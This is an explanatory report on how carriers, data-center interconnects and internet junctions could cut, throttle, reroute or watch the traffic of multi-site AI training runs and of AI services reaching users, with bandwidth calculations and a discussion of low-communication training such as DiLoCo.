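# Network carriers and interconnects as points of control over AI training and inference

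## How does an AI cluster connect to other clusters and to its users?

An AI cluster is a group of specialized processors, usually graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips, that work together as one computer. The largest clusters hold more than a hundred thousand chips and fill several buildings. Owners use clusters for training and inference. Training produces a model by processing enormous quantities of text and other data and adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. Inference is running a finished model to answer requests. Both involve sending data over networks, many of which belong to carriers, which are companies, such as telephone firms and wholesale fiber operators, that transport data for others.

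### What the chips send

*The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on training traffic, divides each training step into four phases. First, the model makes predictions on a small batch of text. Second, a backward pass computes a gradient for each parameter, a number that indicates how the prediction error would change if that parameter changed. Third, the chips add up the gradients from several batches. Fourth, they use the totals to update the parameters. One step typically covers one million to ten million tokens, the word fragments that language models read.

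A single chip would need years for a large model and could not hold it in memory, so engineers split the work. In data parallelism, each chip (or group of chips) keeps a full copy of the model and processes a different portion of the data. The copies must combine their gradients before every update, or they would drift apart into different models. Because there is one gradient per parameter, the data that each copy has to share is about as large as the model itself:

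size of one exchange = number of parameters × bytes per value

At the usual 2 bytes per value, the tutorial's small example of 128 million parameters produces 256 megabytes of gradients per step. By the same formula, a model with one trillion parameters produces 2 terabytes, although the traffic on the wire also depends on how the software combines the gradients. Engineers can also split the model itself across chips. In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds a few consecutive layers and passes intermediate results to its neighbors. Tensor parallelism divides the arithmetic inside every layer. It requires about four joint exchanges per layer for each batch, so it suits only the shortest and fastest links.

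In synchronous training, all sites exchange updates at every step and wait for one another before continuing. Low-communication training lets each site work alone for many steps between exchanges. The best-known example is the DiLoCo family of methods. Inference uses much less network capacity per user, since a typed question and its answer amount to a few kilobytes.

Engineers measure link capacity in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits. A fast home connection carries one gigabit per second (Gbps). A terabit per second (Tbps) is a thousand times that, and a petabit per second (Pbps) is a million times. Koley and Singh (2026) calculate in *How we evolved Google's global and data center networks* that a petabyte of training data takes 22.2 hours to cross a 100 Gbps link and 0.7 hours at 3.2 Tbps. The 2-terabyte exchange above would take 160 seconds on the first link and 5 seconds on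 the second, and in synchronous data parallelism it recurs at every step.

### Four things that the controller of a link can do

A party that controls a link, or the equipment at either end of it, can stop, slow, reroute or watch the traffic. *A Survey of Worldwide Censorship Techniques* (Hall et al., 2023) gives examples of each from the ordinary internet.

Someone can cut a connection by unplugging a cable, or a state can order its carriers to withdraw the routes that lead to their networks, as happened in Egypt and Libya in 2011. Throttling slows a connection without cutting it. Iran has limited the bandwidth for encrypted web traffic to push people towards unencrypted traffic. Rerouting sends traffic along a path that neither end chose. When Pakistan Telecom changed its routes in 2008 to block YouTube within Pakistan, the change spread abroad, and networks in other countries sent their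 YouTube traffic to Pakistan for hours.

Watching traffic does not require interrupting it, because an optical splitter can copy the light in a fiber while the original signal travels on. Carriers and states often combine watching with the other actions by using deep packet inspection (DPI) equipment, which classifies traffic by its content or pattern and can then block or slow it. The most restrictive way to use this equipment is to enforce a whitelist, which blocks everything except approved users or services.

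### From a chip in one data center to a chip in another

A gradient that leaves a chip first crosses the cluster fabric, the network that joins the chips inside one site. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* describes a typical arrangement at the company's Fairwater data centers, where up to 72 GPUs in a rack share very fast direct links and an Ethernet network connects GPUs across the site at 800 Gbps. Google's newest fabric joins 134,000 chips and can carry 47 Pbps between one half of them and the other, according to Koley and Singh. The site's operator runs the whole fabric. If a company rents its chips, that operator is a cloud provider, which holds all four powers over its tenant. No carrier is involved in this part of the network, and an outsider would have to get into the building or the equipment to exercise any of those powers.

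The next stretch joins buildings on a campus and campuses in a region. Companies spread their data centers out this way because a single site runs out of electric power and floor space. DIGITIMES, a trade publication, puts the usual distance between such data centers at 2 to 20 kilometers. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes how the company connects Prometheus, a cluster with a planned power capacity of one gigawatt. A separate layer of large switches collects traffic from each building's fabric and passes it to other buildings and regions. Between two regions this layer can carry 16 to 48 Pbps, and the upper figure equals 48 million home connections running at 1 Gbps each. The fabrics inside the buildings could still send about 4.5 times as much traffic as their links into this layer can carry. Meta encrypts the links between these switches, so someone who tapped one could see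 how much data passes and when, but could not read it.

Beyond the campus, the gradient travels over a data-center interconnect (DCI), a high-capacity optical link between data centers. These links can be a few kilometers long, or potentially thousands in what the equipment maker Nokia and others market as "scale-across" networking. An operator's backbone, also called a wide area network (WAN), is the long-distance network that joins all its sites. Meta's *10X Backbone* (2025) describes how the equipment changes with distance. Simple optical plugs suffice up to about 3 kilometers, and a stronger type up to 10. Beyond that, Meta combines 64 signals of 800 Gbps on each pair of fibers, for a total of 51.2 Tbps per pair. Routes of more than 150 kilometers also need amplifier sites along the way.

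A link of 16 to 48 Pbps between two Prometheus-style regions would fill roughly 310 to 940 fiber pairs at 51.2 Tbps per pair. Few existing routes have that many to spare. Meta reports that it usually has to lay new fiber, and that the link between two of its AI sites needs twice the capacity of the global backbone it had built over the previous ten years. Local authorities issue the construction permits, so they have some say over a link before it is built.

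A company that does not lay its own cable can get either dark fiber or lit capacity from a carrier. A dark fiber customer buys or leases bare glass strands in the carrier's cable and attaches its own equipment at the ends. With lit capacity, the carrier runs the equipment and sells a number of gigabits per second. A carrier that sells lit capacity can take all four actions from its control room, because all the traffic passes through its machines. On dark fiber, the carrier can still disconnect the strands, delay a repair or clip a tap onto the glass, but it has no convenient way to reduce the speed because none of its machines are in the path. Customers often hold dark fiber under an "indefeasible right of use", a long-term right that the seller cannot simply revoke. When US regulators count an established local carrier's competitors in a telephone exchange, the Code of Federal Regulations'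 *Terms and definitions* (2014) treats strands held under such a right as no longer the carrier's own.

*GeoPipe* (2025) starts from the observation that training across sites typically runs over shared city and long-distance links with limited bandwidth. It presents a method for such training and a test on 64 Huawei chips in three data centers. Unlike Meta, Google and Microsoft, which have private networks, an operator using shared links has to share capacity with other customers, and where a carrier owns the link, that carrier controls it.

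### Three meanings of "interconnect"

The word "interconnect" appears at almost every stage of this path, but its meaning varies. Chip engineers use it for links between processors, or between the separate pieces of silicon inside one package. Data-center operators use it for the data center interconnect (DCI), which the market research firm IDC defines as fast and secure connectivity between multiple data centers. ABI Research's *Data Center Interconnect (DCI) Is Now a Four-Layer Stack* applies the term to everything from chip-level links to those between data centers. For the links between chips in a site, "cluster fabric" is the less ambiguous name.

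Interconnection has a different meaning in telecommunications law. The European Union's *European Electronic Communications Code* (2018) defines it as the physical and logical linking of public networks so that one operator's users can reach another's users or services. The US definition is similar: the linking of two networks for the mutual exchange of traffic. A private fiber between two buildings of one AI company would normally fall outside the European definition. Rules that require carriers to interconnect therefore mainly affect the path to the user. These rules may be narrowed in the United States, where a proposal in the Federal Register (2025) would end the requirement for the established local carriers.

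### From a user to the model

When a user sends a question to a model in another country, the user's device first gets the numerical address for the service's name from a domain name system (DNS) server. The user's internet provider usually runs this server. The server's operator can see which names people look up, and can withhold an address or supply a false one. This is a weak form of control. Hall and colleagues recount that when Turkey blocked Twitter through DNS in March 2014, people got around the block so easily that Turkish providers had to start blocking the numerical addresses themselves.

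The question then enters the access network, the fixed or mobile network to which the user subscribes. Its operator can take all four actions against any customer. Hall and colleagues note that governments often exercise control through access providers because these companies are easy to list and usually fall under the government's jurisdiction.

An access network rarely extends to the model's data center, so a user's question has to pass to another network. The internet consists of tens of thousands of autonomous systems, each a self-contained network run by one organization and identified by its own number. Two of them can exchange traffic by peering, a direct connection that gives each access to the other and to the other's customers. A network can also buy transit. *Competitive conditions on transit and peering markets*, from the research institute WIK, explains that transit typically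 gives the buyer access to the entire internet through the seller. Many networks peer at an internet exchange point (IXP), which the *Article 6 definitions* of the European Union's NIS2 Directive describe as a facility that connects more than two independent networks.

The parties at these junctions can slow traffic without any special equipment. BEREC (2024), the body of European telecommunications regulators, notes that if a content company and an access provider cannot agree to enlarge their connection, the user's video stream may suffer. BEREC also found that where a service needs low delay and high bandwidth, peering can replace transit more easily than transit can replace peering. A company that loses a direct connection may therefore still reach its users, but over a worse path.

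Routers choose among available paths using the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), through which each network announces the addresses it can reach. A network that announces another network's addresses, by mistake or on purpose, can attract traffic meant for them. In 2018, announcements of this kind diverted traffic for several million Google addresses towards China Telecom, and Google's cloud customers lost service for more than an hour. Meta also uses BGP between the switches in its clusters, but there Meta configures the routers at both ends.

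Where the path crosses a border, it passes through a national gateway, the point or set of points that carries a country's international traffic. A state that controls the gateway can take all four actions against everything that enters or leaves. But Hall and colleagues observe that a gateway cannot be used to identify what users inside the country send to one another, and by the same logic it gives no control over a model whose chips and users are all on the same side of the border.

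A user's question often passes through a content delivery network (CDN) before it reaches the AI company's servers. A CDN is a set of servers close to users that normally keep copies of web pages. It has no stored copy of a newly generated answer, but it also serves as a protected entry point, so a fault there shuts users out. The CDN operator Cloudflare began to fail at 11:20 UTC on November 18, 2025, which took ChatGPT and Claude offline even though Cloudflare ran neither model. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) traces the failure to a change of permissions in one of the company's databases and rules out an attack. *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (SiliconANGLE, 2025) puts the downtime at about five and a half hours.

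The AI company or its cloud provider owns the last stretch of the route from a user to the cluster. Meta has one backbone for traffic between its data centers and another that connects them to edge locations, where its network meets those of outside carriers. Google has more than 200 edge locations, and the closer one is to the user, the fewer outside parties handle the user's question. Inside Google's data centers, the question travels over a different network from the one the chips use to exchange gradients.

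The company that owns the chips often doesn't control the links that connect its data centers to each other and to its users. With enough money, it can remove most outsiders from the path between its data centers, but it can hardly ever do so on the path to the public. Some of these links are chokepoints, meaning that an outside party controls them, others depend heavily on them, and they are hard to replace. Many are not, and cutting them would do little more than reroute traffic.

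## What happens to a multi-site training run when the links between sites slow down or fail?

The effect depends mainly on how often the sites have to exchange data. A synchronous run stops within seconds of losing an irreplaceable link. With low-communication training, the sites can keep working through the same outage and may lose little time. AI companies have published research on both approaches but disclose much less about how they train their largest models.

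### Why companies train across sites

Electric power is the main reason to split a training run across sites. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, an analysis by the research organization Epoch AI, cites projections that training clusters will reach 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade. No power plant in the United States has that much capacity. Requests to connect 200 megawatts or more to the grid take over 55 months to process, and utilities hesitate to build transmission lines for a single customer that might go bankrupt. A company can avoid part of this problem by building several smaller data centers, each near a power plant with spare capacity.

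Microsoft gave the same reason, along with a shortage of land, when it linked its Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin. Its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes the two sites as parts of one system that can work on a single training job. Microsoft named no model that it had trained across both sites. The Wisconsin site is a very large cluster by itself. Epoch AI estimates its mid-2026 capacity at the equivalent of 446,000 H100s, NVIDIA chips that analysts often use as a unit of computing power.

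According to Epoch AI, Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several neighboring buildings, and NVIDIA tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains across several nearby buildings. Each copy of the model stays within one building or part of one, because the chips that share a copy must exchange data with little delay. Only the gradients exchanged between copies travel between buildings.

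Smaller companies can now rent something similar. Lagonsin's *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (2026) reports that the cloud company WhiteFiber sells two data centers 83 kilometers apart as a single cluster. The cluster depends on an outside carrier, Zayo, which supplies the 12 strands of dark fiber that link the two sites. WEKA, WhiteFiber's storage supplier, puts the link's capacity at 136 Tbps and its round-trip time at 0.9 milliseconds in *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026).

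Some organizations train across sites because their data cannot move. Three US nuclear weapons laboratories, Sandia, Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos, trained versions of Meta's Llama model with up to 70 billion parameters this way. According to *From Pilots to Production* (2026), they sent the model's parameters over the network while each laboratory kept its own data. They first experimented with public scientific papers and later used the method on classified machines.

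### How long an exchange takes

In a synchronous run, the time for each exchange between sites has two parts:

synchronization time = propagation delay + gradient bits ÷ bandwidth

The time to send gradients between sites is the propagation delay plus the time needed to push all the gradients through the link. The propagation delay is the time a signal takes to travel along the fiber, about 5 microseconds per kilometer.

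Epoch AI used this reasoning to find out whether a 10-gigawatt training run could work without a 10-gigawatt site. Its hypothetical cluster has 23 data centers beside existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, and 4,800 kilometers of fiber join them in a ring. The model trained on it has 72 trillion parameters, while Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model whose training details Epoch AI knew, has 2 trillion.

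The cluster trains this model on 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion, which takes about 1.8 million steps. To finish in 100 days, the chips have to process each batch in about 5 seconds. Epoch AI wanted each exchange to take at most 5 percent of that time, or 250 milliseconds.

At 16 bits per gradient, one exchange involves:

72 trillion × 16 bits = about 1.15 petabits

The sites add up their gradients by passing partial sums to their neighbors in both directions around the ring. Each link therefore carries about as much data as the whole model. With 6 Pbps between neighbors, the transfer takes about 190 milliseconds. The signal's trip around the ring adds 24 milliseconds, and Epoch AI rounds the total to 220. The run takes about 4 percent longer than it would if the exchange were instantaneous.

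A 6 Pbps link has 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable, but less than half the capacity Meta plans between two of its regions. Epoch AI puts the cost of the whole network at $410 million, compared with about $90 billion for the data centers and $150 billion for the servers.

### What throttling does to a synchronous run

The same formula gives the effect of a slower link. The table assumes 5 seconds of computation per step and no overlap between computing and communicating.

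| Bandwidth between neighbors | Time per exchange | Time per step | Length of a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Pbps (as planned) | 0.22 s | 5.2 s | 104 days |
| 3 Pbps (half) | 0.41 s | 5.4 s | 108 days |
| 0.6 Pbps (a tenth) | 1.9 s | 6.9 s | 139 days |
| 0.06 Pbps (a hundredth) | 19.2 s | 24.2 s | 484 days |
| 0.006 Pbps (a thousandth) | 192 s | 197 s | nearly 11 years |

Losing half the bandwidth adds only four days to the run. With a tenth of the original bandwidth, the exchange between sites adds about 39 percent to the computing time of each step, and with a hundredth, a step takes nearly five times as long as the computation alone. Only a severe reduction in bandwidth would therefore ruin the schedule.

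Slowing one of the 23 links has nearly the same effect as slowing all of them. Every link in the ring has to carry the same data, and no site can start the next step until the exchange is complete, so the slowest link determines the speed of the whole cluster. Even a carrier that supplies only dark fiber could slow a link by disconnecting some of the strands. Epoch AI's links need about 120 fiber pairs each, so a carrier that left only 12 pairs connected would reduce a link's bandwidth to about a tenth.

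Rerouting does much less harm if the new path has enough capacity. If every signal had to travel twice as far, the delay would rise by 24 milliseconds, or about half a percent of the time a step takes. But it is hard to find another path that can carry several petabits per second.

In practice, engineers would overlap part of the exchange with computation, so the table is somewhat pessimistic. The backward pass produces the gradients for the model's last layers first, and the chips can start sending those while they calculate the rest. But even perfect overlap could hide no more than 5 seconds of communication, which is how long the exchange takes at about one twenty-sixth of the planned bandwidth. At one hundredth of the planned bandwidth, each step would still take over 19 seconds.

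The effect on today's clusters would be similar in proportion. For a model with one trillion parameters, an exchange over WhiteFiber's 136 Tbps link would take about 0.12 seconds, if the full rate is available in each direction. Such a delay matters more when steps are shorter.

### What a complete cut does

When a link fails and traffic has no other route, a synchronous run stops at the next exchange between sites. Each site has a full copy of the model, so the run loses at most the step in progress. If the software also crashes, engineers restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the parameters and the other data needed to resume training, and repeat the work done since.

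Large clusters stop so often for reasons other than link failures that their operators already have to be good at restarting. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's runs for its Muse Wonder models averaged one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours, which would be one every 28 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. Even so, Meta spent more than 85 percent of the time in its initial training runs on useful work. A link failure of a few minutes would be one more interruption among many, but an outage of several weeks would force the operator to change the run itself.

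When links fail, the simplest change is to continue with fewer sites. In Epoch AI's ring, a single cut leaves all 23 sites connected in a line, and the engineers could route the data exchange along it. Two cuts split the sites into two groups, and only one can continue the original run. If the cuts isolate one average site, the cluster loses about 4 percent of its chips, and a 100-day run takes four to five days longer.

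The owner's ability to drop a site limits what anyone can achieve by throttling that site's links. If someone cut their bandwidth to a tenth, the owner would do better to drop the site than to accept 39 percent more time per step. The owner therefore can't lose much more than the value of the computing power behind the link. That is a small share of the total in a run across 23 sites, but it is half in a run across two equal sites, which would then take about twice as long. The isolated chips could still do other work, such as inference for nearby users.

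An owner can also pay for a second route. By Epoch AI's estimates, duplicating the entire ring would cost less than 0.2% as much as the data centers and servers. The cost is a minor obstacle compared with getting permits for thousands of kilometers of fiber across many states.

### How low-communication training works

Another defense is to need the links less. Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", in 2023. It works in rounds:

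1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own portion of the training data.
2. Each site trains alone for a fixed number of steps, H, with an ordinary training procedure called the inner optimizer.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from those with which it began the round, and the sites average these differences.
4. A second procedure, the outer optimizer, treats the average as a gradient and uses it to update the shared model.
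5. All sites copy the updated model and begin the next round.

For M sites, with θ standing for the parameters, steps 3 and 4 are:

average difference Δ = (1/M) × sum over all sites of (θ at the start of the round − θ at the site after H steps)

new θ = OuterOpt(θ at the start of the round, Δ)

The outer optimizer also uses momentum, so each update takes the direction of earlier ones into account. This produces a much better model than simply averaging the sites' parameters. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) notes that the DiLoCo researchers could let sites work alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss of performance, which reduces the total data the sites send by a factor of up to 500.

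The original DiLoCo method sends the whole model at once, and training pauses during the transfer. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, splits the parameters into fragments and sends them at different times while the chips keep computing. This removes most of the pause, but the sites must still keep pace with one another, so a site that drops out can halt the rest.

In April 2026, Google researchers removed this last dependence with a method described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026). The method divides the chips into groups called learners, each of which trains without waiting for the others. A program called the synchronizer holds the shared model. When a fragment of the model is due for an update, the synchronizer waits for a minimum number of learners to report, then gives slower ones a short grace period to join.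 In most of the experiments, the minimum was one learner.

The synchronizer then merges the learners' versions of the fragment and sends the result back to them. It weights each learner's contribution by the number of tokens processed since the last update, multiplied by the average number of tokens per step, so learners that have processed more data have more influence and missing learners have none. The experiments used 24 fragments and scheduled one for every step, so the learners shared the entire model every 24 steps. Each transfer could take up to two steps without delaying the computation.

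After a short absence, a learner continues with slightly outdated parameters and catches up through the normal updates. If it has been absent too long, it has to copy the current parameters and the inner optimizer's state from another learner, about three times the size of the model in total. The other learners keep training during the transfer unless it is very slow.

With this design, if a cut cable disconnects a learner from the synchronizer, the rest of the run continues without that learner. The researchers simulated broken chips rather than broken cables, but either failure makes the learner unavailable to the synchronizer. The synchronizer has links of its own, however, and learners that lose contact with it stop receiving one another's progress.

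### How much bandwidth Decoupled DiLoCo saves

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), an article for a general audience, reports simulations comparing a new training method with conventional data parallelism. The new method needed 0.84 Gbps between eight data centers instead of 198 Gbps. When chips failed often, it kept the cluster doing useful work 88 percent of the time instead of 27 percent.

The bandwidth figures are for a model with 5 billion parameters, steps of one second, and chips that spend 95 percent of their time computing. Part of the reduction comes from compressing the data from 16 bits per value to 4. Without compression, the method would need 3.3 Gbps, still only one-sixtieth of what the conventional approach needs.

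The useful-work figures come from a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each of which fails once a year on average, so one fails somewhere in the cluster every 26 seconds. The conventional system stops completely after each failure. Douillard, Rush and colleagues also simulated an "elastic" system that continues with the remaining chips, and it did useful work 58 percent of the time. The elastic system is the fairer comparison for an operator who would drop a failed site, and the gap is much smaller than in the headline comparison.

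In a real test, Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model on eight learners spread across four regions of the United States, which exchanged data at 2 to 5 Gbps. The run was about as fast as one with all eight learners in a single data center. Conventional training over the same links was more than 20 times slower because, by the formula, sending 12 billion 16-bit gradients takes 38 to 96 seconds at those speeds. The researchers call the comparison somewhat contrived, because a company planning a large synchronous run would reserve far more bandwidth in advance.

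If Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model were split into 24 fragments with this method, each fragment would be 12 terabits at 4 bits per value. Sending one during a 5-second step would require roughly 2.4 Tbps, or 1/2,500 of the planned 6 Pbps. Throttling the links to a hundredth of their planned bandwidth would make the synchronous run nearly five times as long, but a run using this method would still have 25 times the bandwidth it needs. This estimate assumes that the method works for a model 6,000 times larger than the one in Google's test, which nobody has shown.

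### The cost in quality

When sites train independently, their copies of the model diverge, and merging them may produce a worse model than synchronous training would. Published results differ on how much worse.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues found almost no difference in quality between models trained conventionally and models trained with Decoupled DiLoCo. They trained 5-billion-parameter models on one trillion tokens and tested them on a set of text benchmarks. The conventional model averaged 70.1 percent and the Decoupled DiLoCo model averaged 69.8, with or without simulated failures. At 9 billion parameters, Decoupled DiLoCo scored slightly higher on text and slightly lower on images. Quality fell a little with 16 learners instead of 8. Compression to 4 bits per value did hardly any harm, but compression to 2 bits increased the model's prediction error by 32 percent.

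Other evidence is less favorable. Epoch AI cites an earlier study of DiLoCo in which moving from one site to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the computing power. If that trend continued, 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as a centralized run to produce an equally good model. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) reports that a DiLoCo run across three different supercomputers reached a perplexity of 34.7, much worse than the 28.2 of a centralized run. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

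Differences in settings may explain much of the disagreement. The supercomputers exchanged updates every 1,000 steps, whereas Google's learners shared the whole model every 24. The supercomputer experiment also used a small model and little data, and Google's researchers found that their method improves relative to conventional training as the amount of data grows. Their 2-billion-parameter model did slightly worse on text than a conventionally trained equivalent when both were trained on 26 billion tokens, but slightly better when both were trained on 1.3 trillion.

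If the less favorable estimate is right, eight sites need 50 percent more computation with DiLoCo. In that case, if someone throttled the links to a tenth of their normal speed, switching to DiLoCo would take the owner slightly longer than putting up with the slow exchanges. At a hundredth, switching would be much faster. If Google's results hold for larger models, an owner who switched would lose almost no time in either case.

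### Evidence from larger runs

Public tests of low-communication training remain well below the scale of the leading models. Google's benchmark comparisons go up to 9 billion parameters, and its run across regions trained a model with 12 billion. The weapons laboratories went up to 70 billion parameters, but they continued training an existing model, which takes much less computation than starting from scratch.

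Groups that pool computers over the ordinary internet have a further handicap because they cannot reserve bandwidth. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from Prime Intellect, is one of the largest models trained this way. Its contributors' machines worked independently for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent 7 minutes synchronizing. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computation than the largest models overall. It thought that much larger runs were technically feasible and that the main obstacle was assembling enough chips.

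Standard DiLoCo also requires every site to have enough memory for the whole model, so the site with the least memory limits the model's size. *FoMoE* (2026) proposes a way around this for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The memory limit matters less to a company with several giant data centers than to a group of small ones. Such a company is also the most likely to have the bandwidth for synchronous training, so it has had little need to prove that methods like DiLoCo work at full scale.

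### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

The calculations so far concern pre-training, the first and most communication-heavy stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. A growing share of computation goes into reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the training chips adjust the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is a form of inference and takes most of the chip time.

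Reinforcement learning divides easily between sites. The chips that generate attempts send back text and scores, which are tiny compared with gradients. They need only an occasional copy of the new parameters, and they can keep using an old one while it arrives. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, attempts often come from a version of the model that is two to five updates out of date. Prime Intellect used this method to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, with more than 800 machines generating attempts.

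Copying the parameters can still cause delays. *TensorHub* (2026) describes a system with its training chips in one data center and the chips that generate attempts in another. With an ordinary transfer, each generating GPU waited 7.8 seconds for new parameters in a 68-second training step. The paper's improved system sends the parameters over the long link once, then copies them within the second data center. Only the first two GPUs had to wait, for 2.5 seconds, and a further refinement hid that delay.

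If someone throttled such a link, the generating site would use an older model than usual. If the link were cut completely, that site's attempts would eventually be too outdated to use, but the training site could continue with attempts from elsewhere. Synthetic data, which is text that one model writes for training another, depends on the network even less. The model that writes it doesn't need updates along the way, and the text can be sent whenever a link is available.

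Epoch AI expects much of the computation in a 10-gigawatt cluster to go to these two uses. Epoch AI's pure pre-training run and the losses in the throttling table are both worst cases.

### Why a single campus avoids the problem

A training run that fits on one campus does not depend on long-distance links. Meta trained its Muse models this way. Lee and colleagues describe how Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, uses miles of fiber to make hundreds of thousands of GPUs in many buildings work as one machine. Meta plans to expand it to about one million GPUs. A carrier outside the campus could interrupt the delivery of training data or the engineers' remote access, but not the exchange of gradients, which does not pass through its network.

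A single campus also works with any training method, including future ones that might need more communication than current methods. It has fewer components that can fail, and the company deals with one set of local authorities instead of several. For these reasons, Epoch AI expects companies to build the largest single sites they can power and to spread a run across several only when they must. One campus under construction in Wyoming could grow to 10 gigawatts under its design.

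Even so, the largest companies are preparing for longer distances. According to Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics*, Meta intends to spread its AI work over regions hundreds of kilometers apart. The more computing power each region has, the less Meta loses if it must continue with only one.

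## How much does serving an AI model to users depend on the network?

Serving a model takes far less bandwidth than training one across several sites, but it requires a working path to each user whenever that user sends a request. A training run that stops for an hour can resume from its last checkpoint and finish an hour late, while a chatbot that is unreachable for an hour leaves its users without service for that time.

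### How much data a million users receive

Suppose a million people are receiving answers at the same moment, each at 100 tokens per second. The text of a token takes up about 5 bytes, so the total is:

1,000,000 users × 100 tokens per second × 5 bytes × 8 bits = 4 Gbps

Four fast home connections could carry that. Actual traffic is much higher because chat services usually stream their answers, sending every few tokens as soon as the model produces them and adding formatting and labels to each piece. Bouazizi (2026) analyzed tests by 3GPP, which writes the standards for mobile networks, in *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G*. Requests in these tests took 4.4 to 5.4 bytes per token, close to the size of the plain text, but streamed answers took 398 to 440 bytes per token. *NetEcho* (2025) reports about 264 bytes of recurring metadata per group of tokens from the application programming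 interface (API) of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which other companies' software uses to send requests to a model.

At 440 bytes per token, serving a million users takes 352 Gbps, and about 99 percent of that is overhead. That traffic would fit in one of the 64 signals that Meta sends through a single pair of fibers. The training link between two Prometheus-style regions would fill at least 310 fiber pairs.

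Text is also a small part of AI traffic. om.co's *Say Hello to the Internet of AI* quotes an estimate by Nokia's chief executive, Justin Hotard, that AI generates about 77 exabytes (77 billion gigabytes) a month, a fifth of all network traffic, and that models process more than 100 trillion tokens a day. If 100 trillion tokens a day all crossed the network at 440 bytes each, they would total 1.3 exabytes a month, less than 2 percent of Nokia's figure. The rest is presumably images, video, files and anything else Nokia counts as AI traffic.

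### How slow a connection must be before users notice

With the overhead included, one user receiving 100 tokens per second needs about 0.35 megabits per second (Mbps). A 56-kilobit telephone modem could deliver 16 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read, although the chat service's web page would load slowly. Making text chat unusable by throttling alone would therefore require slowing it to less than the speed of a 1990s modem. If a carrier reduced everyone's bandwidth equally, video calls and films would become unusable long before text chat did.

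The 3GPP tests show how other uses compare. The testers ran models on their own equipment and simulated two poor connections. One imitated the edge of a mobile cell, with a speed of 5 Mbps and a delay of 120 milliseconds in each direction. The other imitated a congested line, with 1 Mbps and 200 milliseconds. Both also lost some packets, the small units of data that networks send.

| Task | Good connection | Edge of a mobile cell | Congested line |
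|---|---|---|---|
| Text chat, streamed | 6.9 s | 8.0 s | 10.2 s |
| Text chat with a reasoning model | 15.0 s | 17.4 s | 19.7 s |
| Question about an image, streamed | 2.4 s | 4.9 s | 7.5 s |
| Question about an uploaded video | 5.0 s | 19.8 s | 49.6 s |

The times cover the wait for the complete answer. On the congested line, a chat user waited about three seconds longer than on a good connection, and the first words appeared after 1.8 seconds instead of 0.35. The video question took ten times as long. Each video upload was about 1.3 megabytes, which takes more than 10 seconds at 1 Mbps even if nothing goes wrong. The image result depends on how the answer arrives. When the model sent it in one piece, the wait rose only from 9.4 to 11 seconds. Bouazizi also found that the simulator's packet loss could be well above or below the intended rate, so the exact times are less reliable than the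 large gap between text and video.

Ordinary variation in an AI company's response times can hide a moderate slowdown by the carrier, so a user who waits a few extra seconds has little reason to suspect the carrier. With one commercial provider, chat answers took 19.5 seconds on average over an unrestricted connection and 9.8 seconds over a simulated urban 5G connection, which should have been slower. The provider's load had probably changed between the two tests.

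In *MINT*, Nguyen, Kempiak and colleagues (2026) recorded nearly 10,000 sessions with several models and found that text uses moved far less data than image uses. Generating an image mostly uses download bandwidth, while asking about one mostly uses upload bandwidth, which is often slower.

Live video is harder still, because a late frame is useless. *Artic* (2026) describes a test of an AI assistant that watches through a phone's camera. When the bandwidth fell suddenly, frames arrived up to 1.4 seconds late, and low bandwidth also made the assistant's answers less accurate. Losing some packets did little harm in one of the 3GPP tests, where software turned the video into tokens before sending it. Losing 10 percent of the packets changed the number of correct answers by at most 3 out of 125, but at 30 percent the two models did about as well as guessing.

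### Voice and agents

Voice needs little bandwidth. The standard telephone format takes 64 kilobits per second in each direction. But people notice delay in a spoken conversation much sooner than in a chat window, since the usual gap between one speaker and the next is only 0 to 200 milliseconds. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) measured how long three voice agents kept a simulated caller waiting, and found median waits of 2.4, 2.6 and 3.1 seconds.

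Two of these agents used the same speech recognizer, language model and synthetic voice. One ran on the same machine as the simulated caller, while the other sent its audio through a server on the internet and answered 474 milliseconds later than the first. The difference almost disappeared once the researchers subtracted the audio's transit time. The third agent, OpenAI's GPT-Live, began its answer about 0.8 seconds after the caller stopped speaking, according to its own timestamps. Most of the rest of the caller's wait was the audio's round trip through OpenAI's service.

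Voice agents are already slow by human standards, and a carrier could make them slower by adding delay without reducing bandwidth. The congested line in the 3GPP tests would add 0.4 seconds to every reply. That is less than the 0.9 to 1.1 seconds that Popoca Moran and colleagues measured when an agent had to consult another program, such as one that checks a price.

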